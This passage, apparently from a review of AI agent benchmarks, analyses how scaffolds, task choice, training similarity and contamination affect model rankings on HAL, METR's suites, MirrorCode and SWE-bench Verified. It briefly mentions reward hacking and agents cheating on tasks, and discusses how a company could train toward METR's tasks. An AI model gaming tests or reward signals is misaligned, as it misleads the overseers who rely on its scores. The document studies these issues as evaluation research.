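The study also estimates how similar the order of the same models is under two scaffolds on the same tasks. The correlation is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. By the usual normal approximation, two scaffolds would put 82% of model pairs in the same order on CORE-Bench Hard and 55% on Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58, but even at 0.58, the order would differ for about 30% of pairs.

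A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much. In the HAL data, the variance from scaffolds suiting particular tasks is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for models suiting particular tasks, with an estimated 84% probability that the true scaffold variance is larger. If all the models use the same scaffold, this effect is the same for each of them and can't change their ranking. It matters when testers give different models different scaffolds, especially on a suite as small as RE-Bench.

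METR's *February 2026 progress report* lists among the organization's recent work research on how different scaffolds affect time horizons.

These variances also give a rough estimate of how often two agent benchmarks would rank a pair of models differently, even with unlimited tasks on both. If each benchmark has its own scaffold, the two sets of scores share only the variance from general strength. Their correlation is then 0.61/1.31, or 0.47, and about 35% of model pairs switch order. If both benchmarks use the same scaffold, the scores also share the variance from how well each model suits that scaffold. The correlation rises to 0.56, and about 31% of pairs switch order.

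So reversals between agent benchmarks are common, and these estimates suggest most would remain if every benchmark used the same scaffold. HAL's benchmarks are much more varied than METR's two suites, which both consist mainly of technical work at a command line. As expected, METR's suites disagree less, ranking only six of 45 pairs in opposite orders among the ten models from 2025 with results on both.

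### What the sparse data can support

HAL's data have large gaps. Only nine of the 54 models have results on all nine benchmarks, and testers have tried only 182 of the 486 possible model-benchmark pairs. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and at least one built for that benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds are used on only one benchmark each.

Some of the variances are hard to tell apart when a scaffold appears on only one benchmark. If a model does well with that scaffold, the model may suit it everywhere or only on that benchmark. Separating the two requires testing the same model and scaffold together on several benchmarks. HAL has some of this overlap, mostly because one general scaffold covers eight of the nine benchmarks.

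The statistical method can produce an estimate even when the data barely constrain it, so the intervals matter. The standard deviation for how well particular models suit particular scaffolds has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.61, so the variance could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.37. Even if every other variance estimate were exactly right, the reliability of the design with 99 tasks from nine benchmarks and one scaffold could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.85.

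The estimates also depend on the statistical method. The study's main method attributed 1% to 11% of the variation on each benchmark to models suiting particular tasks. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, attributed 40% to 57%. The higher figures are probably too high, because the second method has no category for leftover noise and counts that noise under the other categories. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of any interaction between model and task.

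Removing one model at a time barely changed the results, but removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark. Much of the information that separates strong models from weak ones comes from this benchmark, especially from one scaffold built for it.

Models of similar strength are hard to rank on any benchmark, so low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark is bad. The same tasks could have ranked a more varied group of models well.

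Some outside evidence suggests that the analysis finds real differences. The study ranked the models by estimated general strength and by plain average score, then compared both rankings with the models' results on four benchmarks outside HAL. The ranking by estimated strength agreed better with those results, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. (Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, apart from ties.) But each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and the study could not rule out on any of the four benchmarks that the two rankings were equally good.

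If models suit some benchmarks or scaffolds better than others, adding tasks of the same kind can't average that out. This is true regardless of these estimates, but how much it matters in practice is less certain.

### Why fewer tasks can still preserve a ranking

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), however, reports that agent rankings are stable enough for testers to drop more than half of the tasks. The study used seven of HAL's benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with results for 101 agents. For each benchmark, Ndzomga selected a subset of the tasks and used an agent's results on it to predict the agent's rank and score on the full benchmark. The study made prediction progressively harder by testing new agents that were less and less like the earlier ones used to select the tasks. In one test, the new agents all used a scaffold that none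 of the earlier ones had used.

The rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test. The score predictions became much less accurate in the harder tests. *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 with a new scaffold and 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

Ranks are easier to preserve than scores because they stay the same when a change affects all agents equally. Suppose three agents score 60%, 50% and 40% on the full benchmark, and 45%, 35% and 25% on a harder subset. The subset ranks them perfectly but underestimates each full-benchmark score by 15 points. Its *R*² is about −2.4, so it predicts the scores less accurately than guessing the average for every agent. Ndzomga used regression to correct for such differences, but a correction based on earlier agents can fail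 when a new scaffold changes the relationship between the subset and the full benchmark.

The headline correlations are somewhat optimistic. They come from the best selection method for each benchmark, while the average over all methods was 0.85 to 0.91. The subset is also part of the full benchmark, so some agreement is guaranteed. If 39 of 89 tasks count towards both scores, the two rankings will be similar even if the other 50 tasks measure something rather different.

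The choice of subset makes a large difference. Ndzomga recommends keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to separate agents. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and gave an average rank correlation of 0.94. Random subsets of the same size were much less reliable.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the random subset | Average rank correlation | Worst and best draws |
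|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.36 | −0.19 to 0.73 |

An unlucky draw of four SciCode tasks slightly reversed the agents' usual order. SciCode is an extreme case because most of its tasks are too hard for almost every agent, but METR's April 2025 RE-Bench chart had only five tasks, and models also scored low on it.

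*Agent Evaluation Reliability* ranked models on random samples of tasks from all nine HAL benchmarks. With five tasks from each benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and the same model came first 64% of the time. With 30 tasks from each, the correlation was 0.98, and the same model came first 99% of the time.

The two studies share much of their data, but their results are compatible because they compare different things. Ndzomga ranks agents, meaning model-scaffold pairs, and tests whether part of a benchmark ranks them in the same order as the whole. The HAL reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for such pairs imply that it usually should. The low reliabilities are for models, and measure whether their order would stay the same with a different scaffold.

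Ndzomga's test with a new scaffold doesn't address this, because it compares each new agent's result on the subset with the same agent's result on the full benchmark, using the same scaffold in both cases. Ndzomga argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. That is plausible, and it fits the HAL results if most of the reversals there are between models of similar strength.

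Ordinary questions are easier to recombine than agent tasks because each needs only a single response. *BenchHub* (2025) pools existing question sets so that testers can combine them in new ways. Testers can use it to study how the mix of questions affects a ranking, but it can't show the effect of a scaffold because its questions are not agent tasks.

### METR's re-measurement of January 2026

METR's change of task suite is the closest thing to an experiment on the models in the o3 puzzle. In January 2026, METR retested several of them on its enlarged suite, and their time horizons, in minutes, changed by very different amounts.

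| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |

The models ranked in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 109% longer than GPT-5's on the original suite and only 50% longer on the enlarged one. GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 47% to 77%.

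Changes this uneven could easily have reversed the order of two models that were closer together. A model less than 40% ahead of GPT-5 would have fallen behind it by gaining only 11%, as Opus 4.5 did. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 25% ahead of GPT-5 on the original suite, at 173 minutes. METR's comparison has no new figure for it, but an 11% gain would have taken it to 192 minutes, below GPT-5's new result of 214. The stable order is therefore weak evidence that the choice of tasks doesn't matter, because most of these models were far apart to begin with and the two suites share 155 tasks.

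Of the five models, the two from OpenAI gained the most, which is weak evidence that OpenAI's training suited the new tasks, all of which came from HCAST. Even if the gains had nothing to do with the developer, there would be a one in ten chance of the OpenAI models having the two largest gains, and the confidence intervals are wide.

#### What else changed

METR also revised the estimated human times for 26 tasks, which can change an agent's horizon even if it performs the same. The estimates are rough. METR calculates that about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. In the enlarged suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human times that were measured rather than estimated.

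METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The move affected the scaffold and the prompts. METR ran both sets of tasks on both kinds of software for three models, so the effect of changing the tasks can be separated from the effect of changing the software. The horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | Enlarged suite, Vivaria | Enlarged suite, Inspect |
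|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect, but left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost unchanged. Across the four combinations of tasks and software, o3's horizon was between 1.3 and 2.1 times as long as Claude's, so o3's lead on the broad suite doesn't seem to depend on one choice of tasks or software.

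This doesn't prove that the new tasks suited o3 in particular. If only the new tasks of an hour or more were easier for their length than the old ones, they would help a model with a horizon of an hour and a half more than one with a horizon of an hour. The balance of difficulty between short and long tasks probably did change, because the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell on the enlarged suite while those of newer models rose. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4 started close to o3 and gained 11 percentage points less, though that difference could be chance.

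Changing the software also affected models unevenly. On the original tasks, o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria than with Inspect, which METR considers reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Switching to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% and lengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, so Sonnet 4.5's lead over o3 grew from 30% to 110% on identical tasks. On the enlarged suite, however, o3 did about equally well with both. Any advantage Vivaria gave o3 was therefore limited to the original tasks, and luck between runs may explain part of it.

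METR didn't publish a result for GPT-5 on the original tasks with Inspect, so we can't tell how much of the model's 55% gain came from the change in tasks.

#### The correction of March 2026

Both columns of January horizons are affected by the regularisation mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too flat. According to METR, this tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, exaggerating the difference between them.

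Even if the correction had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by the maximum of 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, Opus 4.5 would still lead on the enlarged suite, with 256 minutes to GPT-5's 214.

METR tested other reasonable ways to fit the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the estimates for most other models varied less. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is larger, often a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers it the most important source of error in its horizons.

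## Whether models do better on familiar kinds of task

METR's January 2026 retest suggests that a new set of tasks can raise one model's measured performance much more than another's. The model that gained more may have been trained on similar tasks, but companies rarely publish what they train on. Researchers have instead used visible properties of tasks, such as whether an agent can check its own work, to examine whether models do better where training was probably heaviest.

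### The argument from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a company may want very many attempts. A program that runs tests can supply the reward with almost no effort, whereas an expert might need hours to judge a research plan. Companies can therefore do the most training on tasks with clear instructions and an automatic score, and their models should improve most on similar tasks.

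Small improvements in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. If an agent has the same chance *h* of failing at each of a task's *n* steps, its chance of finishing is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. When *h* is 2%, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. If training on similar tasks cuts *h* to 1%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 69 steps. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a model of this kind fits METR's data reasonably well. If it is roughly right, two companies' AI models could have very different time horizons even if their training differed only slightly.

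The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes what agents do best more narrowly, as software engineering that is easy and cheap to verify and doesn't need many new ideas. METR's two suites, HCAST and RE-Bench, are both scored automatically, so ease of scoring alone doesn't obviously give models an advantage on either. But if Greenblatt is right and RE-Bench needs more original thinking than HCAST, models should do worse on RE-Bench.

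In the LessWrong discussion of METR's o3 results in April 2025, Thomas Kwa guessed that time horizons would double every 3 to 4 months on well-defined tasks that companies can use for reinforcement learning, and every 7 months on more realistic tasks. Kwa had led METR's time-horizon project with Ben West, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of their colleagues.

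When another user asked for his reasons, Kwa said that in his own work, models were improving faster at well-defined tasks than at working with METR's code. He also thought that a four-month doubling time was faster than progress in most other domains, and that the recent increase in reward hacking showed reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that is irrelevant to realistic tasks. He expected the trend to break eventually, either because companies would learn to train on realistic tasks or because the returns would diminish.

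#### How the prediction has fared

The first half of the prediction has held up fairly well. On METR's enlarged suite, the longest horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in just under ten months, or one every 3.8 months. Kwa also calculated that, at the previous year's pace, horizons would reach 16 hours within 12 months and become too long to measure with HCAST. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, less than 13 months after that calculation.

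This result depends a lot on RE-Bench. Without METR's public tasks, which include RE-Bench, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. If removing those tasks barely changes o3's horizon, as was typical, the doubling time becomes a little over five months.

The second half is harder to check, because realistic tasks usually lack automatic scores for tracking progress. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but it used existing benchmarks, whose tasks are also mostly well defined. If Kwa's two rates had both continued, the ratio between horizons on the two kinds of task would have grown by a factor of about 3 in a year and about 6 by October 2026. A difference that large should be noticeable even with rough measurements of realistic work.

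Even a fully correct prediction would not explain o3's results, because Kwa counted both HCAST and RE-Bench as well-defined.

### Whether companies could target HCAST

A company could also deliberately train on HCAST's subjects. *How to game the METR plot*, by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that this would be easy because the paper that introduced HCAST describes every task in an appendix, sorted by length. Most of the tasks listed at 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could generate practice tasks on these subjects or buy them from a data supplier.

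The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its position on METR's chart. But OpenAI has said it trains its Codex models in these skills, so a company could target HCAST's subjects just by working on what its customers want.

We can estimate how much passing extra tasks lengthens a model's horizon. A commenter on the post gives overall success rates of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the original suite was about three times as long. At that rate, each extra percentage point lengthens a horizon by about 13%. If all 170 tasks counted equally, one extra task would add about 8% and seven would add about two-thirds, which is roughly o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original suite had 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, so to gain that much, a company's model would need to go from failing to passing on half of them. That is a lot to gain from general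 practice on the same subjects, but it isn't impossible.

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's suite, had little effect on most models' 50% horizons, though METR reports that 80% horizons generally fell for the most recent models. This comparison doesn't settle whether models do better on familiar kinds of task, because the appendix also describes the private tasks, and a company that had trained on the listed subjects would do well on both groups.

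RE-Bench would be easier to target than HCAST because METR has published all of RE-Bench's environments in full. If targeting METR's suites were common, models should look too good on RE-Bench, but o3's result in April 2025 was the opposite. The possibility of targeting is therefore a good reason to be careful about comparing horizons with real-world ability, but it does little to explain this gap.

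Commenters on the post also suggested that people may take mental steps on long tasks that they never write down, so a model trained on their written work can't easily learn them. One was willing to bet at even odds that this explains more of HCAST's odd results than skewed training does. The post's author agreed that this was possible, but wasn't sure how much the missing steps would matter once a model learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

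### How much of a task's difficulty its length explains

If familiarity matters, it should help to explain why models succeed at some tasks and fail at others of the same length. To measure how much variation there is to explain, another LessWrong commenter compared the models' average success on each task with the time it takes people, and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in success between tasks that human time accounts for. Commenters on *How to game the METR plot* supplied the figures for the combined sets.

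| Tasks | *R*² |
|---|---|
| SWAA (single-step tasks) | 0.27 |
| HCAST | 0.48 |
| RE-Bench | 0.01 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 0.51 |
| All three | 0.83 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that length matters for HCAST and not for RE-Bench. METR lists every RE-Bench environment at about eight hours, and a property that hardly varies can't explain much variation. If success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, then

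*R*² = *β*²*V* / (*β*²*V* + *σ*²)

where *β* is the slope of the line, *V* is the variance of the logarithm of human time and *σ*² is the variance from everything else. In HCAST, *β*²*V* must be about 0.92 times *σ*² to give an *R*² of 0.48. Suppose RE-Bench has the same slope and the same *σ*², but its times are only a tenth as spread out. Then *V* is a hundredth as large, and *R*² falls to about 0.01, the value that the commenter found.

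Seven tasks are also too few for a reliable *R*². Even if length had no effect, chance alone would produce an average *R*² of about 0.17.

The same arithmetic helps explain why *R*² is much higher for all three suites together than for any one of them, since their tasks take people anywhere from one second to many hours. One of METR's researchers writes that METR created SWAA partly for this reason, and considers it normal scientific practice to test a trend over a wide range. That is a fair defence of the trend, but one can infer little from the *R*² of 0.83 about two tasks that both take people several hours.

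Within HCAST, task length explains about half of the variation. Rough estimates of human time don't seem to be the main reason for the rest, because *R*² falls to 0.41 when the 21 tasks with estimated times are removed. Some of the unexplained variation is luck or error in the measured times, but other properties of the tasks probably matter too. Another commenter noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. The longer group includes RE-Bench, while the shorter one was mostly cybersecurity contests.

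### A direct test of task properties

In 2026, a LessWrong user tested which properties make a task easier or harder for AI agents than its length suggests. The user gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 access to the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and had the model grade the task on about 25 properties. Most were yes-or-no judgements, including:

- whether the task is probably of a kind that leading models were trained on, such as standard coding, machine-learning engineering, data analysis or debugging
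- whether the agent can cheaply check its exact score, or at least a good substitute for it
- whether the agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows
- whether the task needs genuinely new ideas
- whether the agent can improve its score in small steps without having to start again

The user then calculated how far each model's results departed from its fitted time-horizon curve. For task *i* and model *m*, the departure is

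*rᵢₘ* = predicted success rate − actual success rate

so a positive value means that the model found the task harder than its length suggested. The user averaged this over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), and looked for a relationship with each property in three ways. These were the correlation, the difference in average departure between tasks with and without the property, and how well the property predicted whether a task was unusually easy or unusually hard. To guard against picking out lucky results, the user recorded the most promising properties in advance and developed the method on a small subset of the tasks.

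The test found almost nothing. The three properties the user had considered most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In the wider set, the only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks that an agent can solve with known approaches, and it was only just significant on one of the three measures. This property is close to training similarity, so the result slightly supports that explanation, but one borderline result is weak evidence when the test covered so many properties with three measures for each.

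#### Why the null result may be misleading

The user still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the test might have missed this. The tasks are all automatically scored and mostly technical, so the differences may be larger outside METR's suite. GPT-5.4's grades seemed reasonable, but the user had checked only a few. Yes-or-no grades lose information. Errors in human times affect the fitted curve, and so affect how far results depart from it. A model that cheats on a task scores zero even if it could have solved it honestly, which makes an easy task look hard.

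The lack of variety is probably a serious problem for testing the effect of training similarity in particular. Most of METR's tasks involve coding, machine learning or debugging, which the grading instructions listed as examples of familiar work. Suppose GPT-5.4 marked 90% of about 160 tasks as familiar, and departures from the curve had a standard deviation of 0.3. The average difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the test would probably miss the effect even if familiarity raised success by 10 points.

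GPT-5.4 also has no special information about what companies trained their models on, so it could judge only whether a task looked like the kind they would use.

Another problem is that the test could detect only whether training on similar tasks helped a model on some of METR's tasks more than on others. Each model has its own fitted curve, so training that improved a model's results throughout the suite would lengthen its horizon but leave its departures from the curve about the same.

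For explaining why two models rank differently, the biggest limitation is that the user averaged over models. We can split each departure into two parts:

*rᵢₘ* = *aᵢ* + *gᵢₘ*

Here *aᵢ* is how unusually hard the task is for models in general, and *gᵢₘ* is how unusually hard it is for this model in particular, including the model-by-task interaction. Averaging over four models keeps *aᵢ* and removes much of *gᵢₘ*, so the test mostly measured *aᵢ*. But *aᵢ* can't change a ranking, because it cancels when we subtract one model's departure from another's, leaving only the difference between their *gᵢₘ* values.

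For example, suppose OpenAI had trained heavily on one kind of task and Anthropic had not. The two OpenAI models might score 20 percentage points above their curves on that kind of task, and the two Anthropic models 20 points below theirs. The average difference from the curves would be zero, even though training had changed which models did better. A clear positive result would have been just as hard to apply to o3, because a property that helps all four models equally does not change their ranking.

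The same data could support a better test because they include two models from each company. Subtracting one pair's average departure from the other's would show where the companies' models differ, and that difference could then be compared with each property. The test would still not reveal what the companies trained their models on.

After reading many of the agents' transcripts, the user's best guess is that the two properties that matter most within this kind of software task are how close it is to the training tasks and whether the agent can make steady progress by trying something, measuring the result and trying again. The user stresses that this is speculation, and takes the null result as moderate evidence that simple properties can't describe agents' strengths well.

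### MirrorCode and its checkable specifications

Agents do especially well on one recent benchmark that has both of those properties. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI describes 25 programs, ranging from small command-line utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools. The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can also run the original with any input and see the output, so it can find out almost anything about how its own version should behave.

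To solve a task, the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. The agent can check its work against the rest during the run. The scorer runs the finished code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded, so reward hacking is unlikely to explain good results on this benchmark.

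Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* announced the full benchmark in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. No model solved any of the largest tasks, but failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and gives agents a larger budget, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

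Opus 4.7 leads the second-place model by 12 percentage points, but the order of the two is not certain. If we assume, as before, that the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.35 across tasks, a lead measured on 25 programs has a standard error of about 7 points. The 12-point lead is less than two standard errors.

The length of the tasks that models can complete is more striking. The main page for Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Rein (2026) had already presented preliminary *MirrorCode* results, including a version of gotree by Claude Opus 4.6, as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

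Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, nearly seven times Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's main suite. This comparison is rough, because one success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. The best versions of gotree also failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solved under the benchmark's rule. But the comparison still suggests that the same model can handle much longer tasks on one coding benchmark than on another.

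METR's suggested reasons are the checkable specification and possible training on similar tasks. A METR employee later described the benchmark as less representative than hoped of the tasks in the main suite. But several other differences could also contribute:

- **Token budget.** MirrorCode allowed 1 billion tokens for most attempts, compared with at most 16 million for o3 on HCAST.
- **Human times.** The 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is an estimate. If it is too long, the agent's achievement looks more impressive than it was.
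- **Memorisation.** The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training.

Given these differences, the contrast between MirrorCode and METR's suite may not show that models do better on tasks that resemble their training. The larger token budget alone could substantially raise scores on tasks that involve thousands of small corrections.

### Separating checkable tasks from familiar ones

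METR's two reasons would be hard to separate even without the other differences. Companies are likely to train models on tasks that are easy to check, but an agent can also find its own mistakes on such tasks, whatever its training, so either effect could produce a high success rate.

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 45 are both checkable and familiar, 45 are neither, 5 are only checkable and 5 are only familiar. Agents succeed on 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. We can't tell from these 90 tasks which property matters, because each task has both or neither. Only the other ten can separate the two, and that is too few for a precise answer.

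A better approach is to look for tasks that have one property without the other. Nobody outside the companies can be sure which tasks are familiar, but there are plausible examples of each combination.

| | Probably familiar | Probably less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can check its work | MirrorCode in Go | MirrorCode in Ada |
| Agent can't check its work | Scaling Law Experiment in RE-Bench | Much real-world work |

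On MirrorCode's leaderboard, agents generally rebuild each program once in Go, a widely used language, and once in Ada, for which much less training material exists. The documentation, original program and tests are the same, so a lower success rate in Ada would suggest that familiarity with the language matters, although Ada could also be a harder language for the job. If one model's success rate fell much more from Go to Ada than another's, that would be fairly good evidence that familiarity can change a ranking. The published headline score averages over both languages, so it doesn't show this difference.

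Researchers could also test checkability by removing the tool that runs the visible tests, without changing the task. An agent could still write its own tests, so checking would be harder but not impossible. Because the model has already been trained, any fall in the success rate would come from losing feedback during the run. Comparing the fall across models would show whether some depend on feedback more than others.

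RE-Bench offers some indirect evidence because agents can use a command to check their score during a run. If this feedback is a large advantage, models should do better on RE-Bench than their horizons predict. Several models from later in 2025 did, but o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. This could be because only stronger agents can make good use of the feedback, or because the later models were trained on tasks more like RE-Bench.

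### What the messiness ratings add

METR also studied a broader property it calls messiness. Messy tasks are less structured than typical benchmark tasks and closer to ordinary work, where goals may be unclear and success hard to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reports that models did much worse on the messier tasks in METR's suite.

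The training-similarity explanation predicts this, because companies would find messy tasks harder to use for reinforcement learning. But messy tasks are also harder for an agent to check, and may be harder in other ways. People with more experience of a project might deal with messy tasks better too, without any reinforcement learning.

Rates of improvement are a somewhat better test. If most of the progress came from training on clean tasks, horizons should have grown faster on those tasks than on messy ones. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks by messiness and found similar, though noisier, trends. That counts against a strong form of the explanation for models up to early 2025. It doesn't refute Kwa's later prediction, because that prediction was about future models and even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically.

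In later work, METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. An unfamiliar task can't explain this drop, because the work is the same under both kinds of scoring. Training could still have contributed, since rewarding an agent only for passing tests does little to teach it to write clear or maintainable code. If companies differ in how much they rely on such rewards, a model could lead under automatic scoring and fall behind when people judge the same work.

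## Checks for tasks that models have already seen

Contamination, where the test tasks or their solutions are in the training data, is easier to check for than training on similar tasks, because auditors know which texts to look for. Several groups have audited SWE-bench Verified for it. Each of this benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a real bug report (an "issue") in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Tests hidden from the agent then check whether the patched code works. The issues, original patches and tests are public, so a model could easily have seen them in training.

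Most audits look for exposure itself, and few measure how it differs between models, which is what could change a ranking.

### Asking a model to reproduce a task

The most direct check is to ask a model for details it could give only if it had seen the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the official patch and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. Another model judged how much new detail each answer contained. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so the audit doesn't show which model had seen the most tasks.

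A model that gives the right answer may have worked it out from the question rather than remembered it. GPT-5.2, for example, was given the hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It proposed stopping early if the username or password is missing, which matches the official patch, but a good programmer could work out most of this from the hint. Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix only deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task would have seen them in the original code anyway. The quotation shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised some of Astropy, but not that it had seen the solution.

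In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to the model piece by piece and check its responses for details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only an issue and the project's name, and asked which file contained the bug. To account for lucky guesses, it also tested them on tasks from popular projects outside SWE-bench. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on 70% of those whose issues didn't mention a file path. No model exceeded 53% on the tasks from outside projects. This suggests that models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, although part of the gap may arise because some projects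 have more predictable file names than others.

In another test, Liang and colleagues asked models to continue the code from just before each official change. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly was lowest for o3-mini, at 11.7%, and highest for Claude Opus 4, at 31.6%. This gap could reflect uneven exposure to the tasks, which could affect a ranking, but it could also arise because short changes are easy to guess and a stronger model will guess more of them. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) count 161 Verified tasks that need changes to only one or two lines.

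### Comparing older and newer tasks

A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended. If its score is much lower on tasks created after that date, it may have seen the older ones during training, or the newer ones may be harder.

SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that adds new issues every month and marks those older than a model's release, shows how much scores can change without any change in models' exposure to the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 43.8% of the January 2026 tasks and 57.4% of the February ones. The related Kimi K2.5 went from 37.9% to 58.5% and took the lead. Memorisation can't explain the rise, because models are less likely to have seen newer tasks. The February tasks may have been easier, but SWE-rebench also changed its method that month. It removed an 80-step limit, dropped the worked demonstrations and, for some tasks, began giving agents the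 names of functions that the tests use.

Sets of new tasks also tend to be small. The February set has 57 tasks from 46 projects, and its top three models were Claude Opus 4.6 (65.3%), GPT-5.2 (64.4%) and GLM-5 (62.8%). If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.35 across tasks, as assumed earlier, a lead on 57 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so these three models are effectively tied.

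### Disguising the code

Another option is to rewrite the old tasks. Chen and colleagues disguised Verified in four ways. They reworded the issues, renamed each project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The renaming could turn "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", for instance. Their software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the original tests still worked.

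| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's fall isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 points behind, but a lead on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so their order was never clear.

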